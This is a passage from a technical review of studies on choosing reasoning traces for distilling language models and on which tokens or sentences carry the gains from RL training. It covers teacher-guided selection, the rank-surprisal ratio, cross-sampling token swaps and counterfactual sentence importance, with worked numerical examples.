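Liu and colleagues also tried the method on science. gpt-oss-120b wrote nine responses to each of 10,000 science questions, and Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on one of the nine for each question. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 42.9% with teacher-guided selection, 40.9% with GRAPE and 39.9% with random choice. On OlympiadBench, its accuracy was 4.0 points higher with teacher-guided selection than with random choice, although the training questions were not mathematical. Liu and colleagues suggest that Teacher Sentences in science and mathematics share features, such as recalling a key fact when the reasoning stalls.

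Training on the selected responses did make the models more teacher-like. On the 2024 AIME, a model trained on them wrote more Teacher Sentences and fewer Student Sentences than one trained on random responses, at least over the first 800 positions.

*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation* offers a reason why Teacher Sentences might be especially good training material. Fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever the training text contains. If the teacher wrote a token that it gave a probability of 0.1, and the student gives that token 0.4, training pushes the student's probability further above the teacher's. With many samples from the same point in the text, other tokens would push it back down, but a long trace rarely reaches exactly the same point twice. In a Teacher Sentence, the teacher's probabilities are mostly higher than the student's, so raising the student's usually brings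 the two models closer.

DASD-4B-Thinking's training applied this idea through a method called divergence-aware sampling, which favours responses rich in Teacher Sentences. The model scored 88.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025. Those scores also reflect other changes to its training, so they don't show how much the sampling contributed.

### Length as a rival explanation

A response can have many Teacher Sentences because a large proportion of its sentences are teacher-like or simply because it is long. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing responses, using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student:

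| Response chosen for each question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most Teacher Sentences | 58.7% |
| Longest | 57.9% |
| Highest proportion of Teacher Sentences | 56.4% |
| Random | 56.2% |
| Fewest Teacher Sentences | 55.0% |

Choosing the longest response, which requires no probabilities, produced 1.7 points of the 2.5-point gain. Choosing the response with the highest proportion of Teacher Sentences produced only 0.2. Liu and colleagues see the poor result from choosing responses with the fewest Teacher Sentences as indirect support for their hypothesis, but such responses also tend to be short, so length could explain the result equally well.

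The full method scored 0.8 points higher than simply choosing the longest response. Changing the threshold β had a larger effect. The average was 58.0% with β at 0.05, 58.7% at 0.1 and 57.6% at 0.15, so at the highest threshold the method did slightly worse than choosing the longest response. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method isn't very sensitive to β, because all three settings beat random choice. But if the count mostly reflects length, almost any reasonable threshold would beat random choice.

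Longer responses could help for several reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer responses allow training to influence more positions. Longer responses also provide more training text, because the researchers matched the number of responses, not the number of tokens. A longer response from the same teacher may also contain more checking, or more intermediate steps that a small model would otherwise have to work out for itself.

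The result for proportion may understate the value of teacher-like sentences. Traces tend to begin with a run of Teacher Sentences, which takes up more of a short response than a long one, so choosing by proportion could favour short responses. If it did, something must have compensated for their shorter length, since the method still matched random choice. Researchers could separate the effect of Teacher Sentences from that of length by pairing responses to the same question that are almost equally long, then training one model on the response in each pair with more Teacher Sentences and another on the response with fewer.

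Choosing longer responses doesn't always help. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected 33 responses to each of 5,000 mathematics problems, three from each of 11 teachers. Choosing the longest response to each problem beat random choice for two students and did worse for three. In *LARK*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a pool of the same design and found that choosing the longest response did worse than random choice for all three of their students. But the longest of 33 responses will often come from whichever teacher writes the most, and that teacher may not suit the student. Liu and colleagues chose among responses from a single teacher, so choosing by length couldn't change the teacher. The results from the larger pools therefore don't rule out length as the main reason for Liu and colleagues' gain.

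### Traces that suit the student

GRAPE is based on the idea that a student learns best from text close to what it would write itself, which is the opposite of the idea behind teacher-guided selection. Among the correct responses to a question, GRAPE chooses the one with the highest geometric mean of the student's token probabilities, the same average that provenance tracing takes over a sentence. Suppose two responses are equally long, and the teacher gives every sentence in both a probability of 0.70. The student gives every sentence 0.60 in the first response and 0.45 in the second. GRAPE chooses the first response. Teacher-guided selection chooses the second because, with β at 0.15, all of its sentences are Teacher Sentences and none of those in the first are.

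*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) gives a reasonable argument for training on text familiar to the student. Each step in a trace depends on the earlier ones, so a student that writes differently from its teacher drifts from the teacher's path and soon encounters situations that its training never covered. The paper therefore recommends traces that are correct and reachable by the student. In *TraceForge* (2026), traces in a style familiar to the student produced scores 3.7 and 7.1 points higher than the teacher's own traces did, with the same questions and answers.

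In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured more directly whether a student can use a correct solution. They showed a student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a solution and had it write four continuations from each point. Across 1,000 solutions, 71.0% of continuations reached the right answer for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9% for one with 4 billion. Half of the solutions were chosen because the smallest model had trouble with them. On that half, 48.0% of the smallest model's continuations were right, compared with 84.8% of the largest model's.

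A solution that suits one student may not help a smaller one much. However, the student's initial success on a problem and the solution's length together explained about 60% of the variation in these results. The measure may therefore largely reflect how hard the problem is for the student rather than how well the student can follow a particular solution. Giving the student two different solutions to the same problem would help distinguish these explanations. Li, Guo and colleagues used the measure to study different training objectives, so their results don't show whether using it to choose traces would produce a better model.

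### Unfamiliar but within reach

Yang and colleagues found that familiarity alone doesn't reliably predict how well a student learns from a teacher's responses. They trained five students on each of the 11 teachers' responses and checked how well various measures predicted the ranking of the resulting scores. The strength of the rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, averaged 0.49 for the student's average log-probability, a measure of familiarity, and 0.53 for the length of the responses. For the teacher's own test performance it was 0.23. gpt-oss-120b outscored Qwen3-8B on the tests, 88.3% to 82.5%, but was the worse teacher for every student. This weakens Liu and colleagues' explanation for their correlation, because imitating a stronger model doesn't reliably produce a stronger student.

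Yang and colleagues argue that the best traces surprise the student without being alien to it. Their measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, uses two quantities for each token. Surprisal is −ln p, where p is the student's probability, and rank is the token's place when the student's options are ordered from most to least likely. They add up the ranks across the trace, counting any rank above 100 as 100, and divide by the total surprisal. Lower is better. Three invented tokens show how it works:

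| Student's probability | Rank | Surprisal | Rank ÷ surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.51 | 1.96 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 2.30 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 4.61 | 4.34 |

The second token has the best ratio because the student would rarely write it but still ranks it near the top. The average correlation with the students' scores was 0.86, but it fell to 0.70 when the researchers capped ranks at 50 instead of 100, so the exact figure depends on a fairly arbitrary setting.

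Choosing one of the 33 responses by this ratio beat random choice by 6.4 to 8.4 points, far more than the gains from teacher-guided selection. But most of this improvement seems to come from avoiding unsuitable teachers. For Qwen2.5-7B, random choice gave 45.7% and the ratio gave 53.2%, while training only on the best single teacher's responses gave 52.0%. Across the five students, the ratio's results ranged from 0.5 points below the best single teacher's to 1.2 points above. Once the teacher is a good match, the choice among responses seems to make only a modest difference, which is consistent with the size of the gains Liu and colleagues report.

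LARK takes a similar approach, estimating how quickly the student's loss would fall if it trained on each response. Qwen2.5-7B assigned the correct next token an average probability of 0.282 in the responses LARK chose, compared with 0.449 in the whole pool. In the chosen responses, it also concentrated its remaining probability on fewer wrong tokens, which Yu and colleagues interpret as near misses that give a clear signal for correction. With one response chosen per problem, LARK beat the other methods on average for all three students, while GRAPE did worse than random choice for all three.

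These two studies disagree about which teachers are suitable, even for the same student. Yu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B scored above 65% on the AMC, a mathematics competition, after learning from gpt-oss-120b or Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, and below 55% after learning from Magistral-Small or Nemotron. Yang and colleagues, who averaged scores on four mathematics tests, found the reverse. Qwen2.5-7B reached 40.7% with gpt-oss-120b and 35.2% with Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, but 47.6% with Magistral-Small and 48.3% with Nemotron. Details of the training or testing must therefore matter a great deal, and it would be unwise to treat suitability as a fixed property of a trace and a student.

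### How far the findings conflict

Liu, Yang and Yu and their colleagues all found that the most familiar response is usually not the best one to learn from. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation* partly supports this with experiments on sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more varied as it rises. When the teacher, gpt-oss-120b, wrote its responses at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6, they were harder for the student to fit, but the student's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 71.9% to 76.1%. With a different teacher, the same change raised the score on the 2024 AIME and slightly lowered it on the 2025 one. Training on low-temperature responses first and high-temperature ones afterwards gave the best results with both teachers, which suggests that familiar text may be most useful early in training.

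The methods differ more on very unfamiliar text. Teacher-guided selection sets no upper limit on how unfamiliar a sentence can be to the student. If the teacher gives a sentence a probability of 0.5, it counts equally whether the student gives it 0.3 or 0.001. The rank-surprisal ratio would usually favour the sentence in the first case and penalise it in the second. Liu and colleagues tested students with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each with responses from one teacher, and even the most teacher-like responses may have been familiar enough for the students to learn from. The lack of a limit could be a serious weakness for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, or for a pool that includes a badly matched teacher.

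In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) compared how likely responses were under teachers and under students. They reused responses that a teacher had generated during its own reinforcement learning, and selected the ones most likely under the teacher as a substitute for GRAPE that takes less compute. Students trained with the full method, which also used incorrect responses, did about as well on average as students trained on new responses from the teacher after its reinforcement learning.

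The substitute relies on the finding that a student's most likely response tended to be likely under the teacher too. Agreement was highest for students from the teacher's own model family and lowest for Gemma-2-2B. Both models assign high probability to responses that are easy to predict, so choosing by either probability selects similar text. Teacher-guided selection uses the gap between the two probabilities, which largely removes what they have in common. The agreement therefore says little about whether choosing by the gap is better than GRAPE, and the experiments by Liu and colleagues remain more direct evidence.

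The ranking of methods changes again on other kinds of task. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. On new MuSiQue questions, choosing traces by the student's own probability gave 54.6%, the rank-surprisal ratio 56.8%, and LARK 53.9%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar test that the model hadn't trained on, LARK was slightly ahead of the other two. Each score comes from 1,000 questions, so its margin of error is about three points either way, which covers most of these differences. Training on the answers alone, with no traces, gave 56.2% on MuSiQue but only 47.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the three selection methods reached 60.0% to 63.0%. Comparing traces on a single test can therefore miss much of their value.

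## Whether a few divergent tokens cause the gain from training

Training a model on different texts, as Liu and colleagues did, changes many things at once, including how much text the model learns from. Researchers can test cause and effect more directly by replacing a few tokens while a model writes, letting it continue, and seeing whether its accuracy changes. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning. They chose which tokens to replace based only on how far the two models' predictions differed, which makes this the strongest causal test so far of units defined without reference to meaning.

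Because the two models share a vocabulary, researchers can compare them token by token, without averaging over sentences as provenance tracing does.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Given the same preceding text, the base model has one set of probabilities for the next token, P, and the trained model has another, Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

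KL(P ‖ M) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ)

The result is 0 when the two sets are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when they have no token in common.

Suppose the only possible tokens are "So" and "Wait". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the trained model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so:

KL(P ‖ M) = 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.4) ≈ 0.092

KL(Q ‖ M) = 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.081

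The divergence is half of the sum, or about 0.086.

Meng and colleagues add one step. When their models generate text, they use only the most probable tokens, as many as it takes to reach a total probability of 0.7. The researchers make the same cut before they compute the divergence, which can change the result a great deal:

| Base model ("So", "Wait") | Trained model ("So", "Wait") | Divergence before the cut | Divergence after the cut |
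|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.086 | 0.274 |
| 0.71, 0.29 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.094 | 0 |

In the second row, training made the model much more confident, but the divergence is zero because both models would always write "So". The cut makes sense for a study of what the models write, but it could make the effects of training look sparser than they are. When Meng and colleagues repeated the calculation without the cut, the great majority of positions still had a divergence near zero.

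### How few predictions change

Meng and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, SimpleRL and DAPO. SimpleRL's training kept the model fairly close to the base. DAPO's training had no penalty for moving away from the base and allowed larger increases in a token's probability at each update. On the trained models' own responses to the 2024 AIME, the divergence from the base was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

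Larger divergences were most common at the start of a response and became somewhat more common again at the end. Even where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three in over 90% of cases for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO, so training had mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly.

A companion paper from the same team, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Meng et al., 2026), offers an explanation. It shows that training on a token with probability p changes the model's raw scores for the next token by an amount proportional to 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.1 therefore has 90 times the effect of one with a probability of 0.99. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own text, and it gave most of the tokens in that text a high probability, so most positions hardly change.

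These figures compare the two models' predictions on the same text, not the texts they would generate separately. If the trained model opens with an unusual word, the base model's predictions may match the trained model's at nearly every later position simply because the preceding text already resembles the trained model's output. The base model might have generated a very different text on its own.

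### Swapping tokens between the models

Cross-sampling tests whether the few large differences matter. One model writes by default and the other supplies selected tokens:

1. Both models read the text so far and compute their probabilities for the next token.
2. If the divergence is above a threshold, the program draws the token from the second model. Otherwise, it draws from the first.
3. The program adds the token to the text, and both models continue from there.

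In the forward direction, the base model writes the response and the trained model supplies the selected tokens. The reverse direction switches these roles. Meng and colleagues also limit the number of swaps per response, and once the limit is reached, the model writing the response finishes it alone. Gradually raising the limit shows how accuracy changes with the number of swaps.

The second model often draws the same token the first would have used. The table therefore gives both the number of tokens taken from the second model and the number that changed the text, averaged per response on the 2024 AIME.

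| Training | Direction | Tokens taken | Tokens changed | Share of response changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Forward | 75 | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% to above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Reverse | 51 | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% to below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Forward | 410 | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% to above 44% |
| DAPO | Reverse | 258 | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% to below 8.5% |

Changing a few dozen tokens was enough to raise the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy, and changing slightly fewer removed SimpleRL's gain. DAPO's larger gain required more changes. Accuracy changed gradually as more swaps were allowed. The first few swaps made a measurable difference, but no single swap was decisive on average.

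The forward result is partly guaranteed. With a threshold of zero, the trained model would supply every token on which the two models differ at all, so the output would be the same as the trained model's own. Some threshold must therefore recover the gain from training, and the main finding is how few swaps that takes.

The same point applies with more force to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026). Both models always wrote their most probable token, and the researchers replaced the base model's choice with the trained model's wherever the two differed. Every token in the resulting text was therefore the trained model's first choice, so the accuracy could hardly have differed from the trained model's. The researchers treat the exact match as causal evidence. They also found that the two models disagreed at only about 1% to 4% of positions.

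### Controls with other positions and other tokens

Tokens from a stronger model might help wherever they are inserted. Meng and colleagues tested this in an appendix by letting DAPO supply tokens at random positions on the 2024 AIME. Accuracy rose much more slowly than with swaps chosen by divergence. This is expected because the two models would have written much the same thing at most random positions. They report no equivalent control for the reverse direction, where one would be useful because almost any disruption might hurt a model's reasoning. A fair test would replace the trained model's tokens with other plausible tokens from the same model.

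Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding version in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters supplied the tokens for a base model with 0.6 billion. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Tokens from the larger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 13.0% |
| A random 25% | 26.4% |
| The first 25% | 25.7% |
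| About 4%, where the models disagreed most | 29.1% |

In the third row, the larger model wrote the whole opening, which settled every early disagreement. This did worse than a much smaller number of swaps spread over the response, so later disagreements must matter too. However, the larger model scores 78.1% by itself, so swapping 4% of the tokens closed only about a quarter of the gap between the two models. Shen and colleagues report a recovery of 91%, but they measure it against a reasoning model the same size as the base model, and they count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

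Another control keeps the positions but changes the tokens. Akgül and colleagues inserted a random choice from the base model's 20 most probable tokens at the points of disagreement, and accuracy was no better than the base model's. This rules out the idea that any change at these points helps, but a token ranked 15th may be a poor choice for reasons unrelated to training.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used the base model's own first choice as a better substitute. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and intervened wherever the base and trained models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. The trained model always began with "Alright", so they also tested that word alone.

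| How the response was written | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's first choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Trained model's first choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The trained model's tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The base model's first choices at the same kind of position added only 1.5 points to the effect of "Alright", while the trained model's added 5.2. Most of the benefit therefore comes from which token the trained model chooses, rather than from avoiding an unlucky draw.

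Akgül and colleagues also tested the idea through training. They had a base model attempt a few dozen problems and collected its right and wrong attempts. They trained it only at positions where it was uncertain about the next token, and kept its predictions elsewhere close to the original. The resulting models matched or exceeded models trained with reinforcement learning, though this method used none. This is good evidence that changes at a small number of positions can produce the gain. Unlike the swaps, this test doesn't depend on a second model to supply the right tokens.

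### What the swapped tokens look like to a reader

These experiments bear on the dispute over semantic categories because many of the swaps would seem insignificant to a reader. Meng and colleagues found that the base model's substitutes were mostly plausible and often equivalent in meaning to the tokens they replaced, yet together they ruined the trained model's reasoning. The word "the" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but the divergence was low in the great majority of its occurrences. A list of important words therefore couldn't identify the positions where the models differ.

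Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The responses contained 9,099 visible swaps, about 240 each. Three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Openings and pauses such as "Alright" and "Wait", and the prefix "Re", made up only 2.6%.

They also tried to get the benefit from reflective words alone by inserting "Wait" at fixed trigger points, but accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Inserting it whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens gave 6.3%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model averages 5.7 uses of "Wait" per response. If "Wait" helps at all, it evidently does so only in the right places.

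Shen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Planning words made up 33.3% of the tokens that the larger model supplied, but only 1.9% of the base model's normal text. However, these percentages cover only numbers, symbols, variables and words on their list of planning words, so they exclude the ordinary wording that dominates Zhang and colleagues' count. The two percentages also come from different models' text. Within the base model's own text, planning words made up 14.1% of the tokens with the highest disagreement, which is about 7.5 times their usual share instead of 17.6 times. That is still a strong association, and it suggests that semantic categories capture some of the same tokens as divergence.

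If 38 swaps raise accuracy, five of them might produce the whole gain while the other 33 are paraphrases that have no effect. Cross-sampling can't distinguish this from a small contribution by each swap, because the swaps act together and each one changes the text that determines later swaps. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by having readers sort the swaps into paraphrases and changes of meaning, then allowing only one kind at a time. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which only the reflective words would come from the trained model.

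Someone who favours semantic categories could also reply that the categories apply to sentences. Changing "the" to "a" may mean nothing in itself but lead to a sentence that checks a result instead of extending it. A reader's description of that sentence would then explain the effect better than the token would. Testing this requires a different kind of experiment, one that replaces sentences and regenerates what follows.

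Divergence doesn't even indicate whether a particular token needs replacing. In the example with "So" and "Wait", the divergence of 0.086 is high enough to trigger a swap at the thresholds in the table of results. If the base model happens to draw "Wait", which the trained model favours, there is nothing to correct. Huang and colleagues therefore used the change in the log-probability of the token that the base model had just drawn:

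Δ = ln p(trained) − ln p(base)

For "Wait", this is ln(0.6 / 0.2), or about +1.1, so the token stays. For "So", it is ln(0.4 / 0.8), or about −0.7, so the token is a candidate for replacement. On the 2024 AIME, replacing about 10% of tokens using this measure matched the trained models' accuracy, fewer than when using divergence. But this measure doesn't explain what was wrong with the replaced tokens either.

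### The effect of a single opening

Researchers have isolated a token's effect only for the first word. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain from training. That figure is imprecise, since starting with "Alright, I" recovered only 17% of the gain (an accuracy of 11.6%), and the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs.

The effect can be much larger. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) searched for the best two-token opening for each of several base models. For Olmo-3-7B, the best opening was a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Longer responses didn't fully explain the gain, because the opening still helped when the researchers cut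 all responses to the same length. It isn't clear why the opening accounts for nearly all of the gain in this study but only about a third in the other, which used a different model, harder problems and a much lower limit on response length.

Wang and colleagues then showed that the word's meaning matters little to this effect. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for a late stage of Olmo's training and repeated that stage. Accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for the same opening after training on the unedited data. "Okay" gave 38.3% in the retrained model.

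A semantic category would fail badly on such a token, since no reader would label "Chicken" as the start of careful reasoning. But Wang and colleagues' explanation is easy to put into words. In the original data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, so the model learned to follow it with that kind of text. The token is an arbitrary cue for behaviour that people can recognise and name.

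### Distilled models change in many more places

The evidence so far concerns reinforcement learning. Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples from a collection of DeepSeek-R1's traces, producing a distilled model like those studied in provenance tracing. Its predictions differed from the base model's at many more positions than the DAPO model's did, and the differences occurred throughout the response. Fine-tuning also promoted tokens that were unlikely under the base model more often than DAPO did.

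Supervised fine-tuning also changed models' parameters more than reinforcement learning did. With equal amounts of data and training steps, the change was about 2.4 times as large in Qwen2.5-32B and about 7 times as large in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that supervised fine-tuning moved models' predictions much further from those of their base models than reinforcement learning did, on both reasoning and other tasks.

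The formula from Huang and colleagues suggests why. A teacher's text contains many tokens to which the student assigns low probability, and each produces a large update. A model trained on its own text encounters fewer of them.

The gain in distilled models is therefore not concentrated in a few tokens, although a minority of tokens may account for most of it. Shen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B generate text, but used tokens from DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama where the two models disagreed most. Using the distilled model for about 20% of the tokens closed about 91% of the gap, again counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. That is roughly five times the share that Zhang and colleagues needed for a model trained by reinforcement learning. It also fits the finding by Venhoff and colleagues that steering a base model closed far less of the gap to distilled models.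 Shen and colleagues did not run the reverse test, so it is unknown how few of the base model's tokens would undo the gain from distillation.

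## Whether a step's meaning matches its effect on the answer

Researchers can test semantic categories directly by replacing a whole sentence, letting the model continue from there and checking whether its answers change. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did this for nearly every sentence in a small set of traces and compared the effects of different kinds of sentence. If plans or checks regularly have larger effects than other sentences, a sentence's meaning is some guide to its effect on the answer.

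The model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled by training on DeepSeek-R1's traces. GPT-4o sorted the model's sentences into eight categories. The most common were calculation (33% of sentences), recalling facts (20%), planning (16%) and managing uncertainty (14%), which covers expressions of doubt, re-evaluation and backtracking.

### Forcing an answer

The simplest way to measure a sentence's effect is to make the model answer immediately before the sentence and again immediately after it. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at each point by adding words that introduce a final answer. The difference between the two sets of answers is the sentence's forced-answer importance. Calculations scored highest on this measure.

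However, forced answering credits a calculation with an effect that may be due to an earlier plan. Someone who has decided how to solve a problem but hasn't done the arithmetic can't yet give the answer, even if the decision made the arithmetic inevitable.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially leaned towards 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 and the leading zero doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. From then on, far more of its continuations reached the answer 19. Forced answering did not detect this sentence's effect, because the model had not yet converted anything.

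### Counterfactual importance

The main measure in *Thought Anchors* lets the model finish its reasoning. For a sentence S, it works as follows:

1. The model continues 100 times from just after S, and the researchers record its final answers.
2. The model continues 100 times from just before S, so it writes a new sentence T in place of S and carries on from there.
3. The researchers discard the continuations in which T means much the same as S.
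4. They compare the two distributions of final answers.

importance(S) = KL( p(answer | T replaces S, T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S) )

KL is the same sum as in the Jensen–Shannon divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ). Suppose a model is counting the divisors of 72 again, and S is "Wait, let me check this by listing them." These numbers are invented:

| Continuations | Answer is 12 | Answer is 10 |
|---|---|---|
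| 100 that keep S | 90 | 10 |
| 30 that replace S with something different | 18 | 12 |
| 70 that replace S with a paraphrase | 63 | 7 |

With S, 90% of the answers are 12. With a different sentence in its place, 60% are. The counterfactual importance is:

0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ 0.31

If the researchers kept the paraphrases, 81 of the 100 replacements would lead to the answer 12, and the importance would be only 0.04. The model nearly always writes some version of this check, so the paraphrases would hide what happens without it. A sentence scores zero if replacing it with something different leaves the answers unchanged, however essential it looks to a reader.

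### Plans against calculations

Bogdan and colleagues chose 10 competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. The researchers left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

Planning and uncertainty sentences had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. A distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the same problems. This is good evidence for semantic categories, because the labels GPT-4o assigned by reading the text predicted the size of an effect measured by experiment.

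The measure still depends on meaning, because step 3 involves judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Bogdan and colleagues did this with a sentence encoder, counting two sentences as different if their cosine similarity was below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median, so about half of all replacements count as different.

The encoder may also make calculations look less important than they are. Encoders of this kind respond strongly to wording and topic, so they might rate "4 × 3 = 12" and "4 × 3 = 14" as nearly identical. The filter would then discard the continuations in which the arithmetic differed. Replacements for calculations did count as different less often than replacements for plans, but this could also be because the context usually determines the next calculation. Comparing the numbers in the original and replacement sentences, as well as their embeddings,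 would help distinguish the two explanations.

Position could also explain some of the pattern, because an early sentence has more of the solution left to influence. Sentences that set up the problem came early and had fairly high importance. Self-checks came mostly in the second half and had less, and statements of the final answer had the least. Comparing plans and calculations at similar points in a trace would help test this.

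Noise in the measure is a smaller worry for this comparison. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about 10 replacements differ from the original. Calculations have fewer differing replacements, and small samples tend to inflate KL. This should make calculations look more important, but Bogdan and colleagues found the opposite.

The researchers also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Attention is divided among many heads, and some, called "receiver heads", concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads focused most on planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28% when the disabled heads were receiver heads, and to 37% when they were other heads in the same layers, so receiver heads matter for reasoning.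 But self-checks received a lot of attention and had little effect on the answer, so attention to a sentence is an unreliable sign of its importance.

### Wrong steps that lead nowhere

Lee and colleagues used their ReasoningFlow graphs to test whether mistakes in a trace affect the answer. They followed the edges from each wrong step to see if any led to a final answer.

| Model | Test | Wrong steps | Never used | Used, but answer correct | Used, and answer wrong |
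|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA-Diamond | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |

On average across these six rows, 79.6% of wrong steps went unused, the model overrode another 6.0% and still answered correctly, and 14.4% led to a wrong answer. This average weights each row equally, although the third row has 61 errors and the fourth has 3,398. Pooling all the errors lowers the share that led to a wrong answer to about 11%.

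The researchers examined 30 of the unused errors by hand. In 40% of cases the model had abandoned the approach, in 33% it had corrected the step soon after, and in 10% it had rejected the assumption behind it. Another 7% were irrelevant facts. In the remaining 10%, the error had actually been used, but the annotation had missed an edge.

When GPT-5.1 replaced the Gemini models as the annotator of DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the share of errors that went unused hardly changed (89.7%), but the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors go unused is therefore much firmer than the figures for what happens to the other errors.

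In most cases, wrong steps led to a wrong answer more often in models not trained for reasoning than in reasoning models. The share of wrong steps that did so was 63% for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME and 60% for DeepSeek-V3 on GPQA-Diamond, but only 10% for DeepSeek-V3 on AIME, so the difference isn't consistent.

"Unused" means that no later step leading to the answer relies on the error as a premise. The error might still affect the answer in another way, such as by prompting a check that makes the final answer right. In the example with binary digits, the model's early answer of 20 conflicted with 19, which later led it to recheck its work. Regenerating the text from just before each error in a sample of unused errors would show how often this happens.

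### Links between particular sentences

Both teams also asked which earlier sentences a given sentence depends on. Bogdan and colleagues used attention suppression, which leaves the trace unchanged. They blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and recomputed the probabilities of all later tokens. The more the probabilities in a later sentence change, the more that sentence depends on the blocked one.

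Attention suppression measures a sentence's effect more directly than regenerating the text, which mixes that effect with the effects of everything that follows from the sentence. But it puts the model in a situation that never arises in normal use, so Bogdan and colleagues compared its scores with a second measure, the change in how often a particular later sentence appears when the model rewrites the earlier one. The two measures correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart.

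Lee and colleagues tested whether attention suppression recovers the links in ReasoningFlow. They computed suppression scores for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, and treated the highest-scoring pairs of steps as predicted links. These predictions were better than chance, but no better than linking each step to the few steps just before it. They also examined 30 pairs that had extremely high scores but no link in ReasoningFlow. The annotation was wrong for 23% of these pairs, and the steps in the other 77% had no connection or only a distant one.

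This is compatible with the finding that plans matter more than calculations, because Bogdan and colleagues averaged over many sentences of each kind. Such an average can show that plans matter more overall even when nobody can tell which later steps depend on a particular plan.

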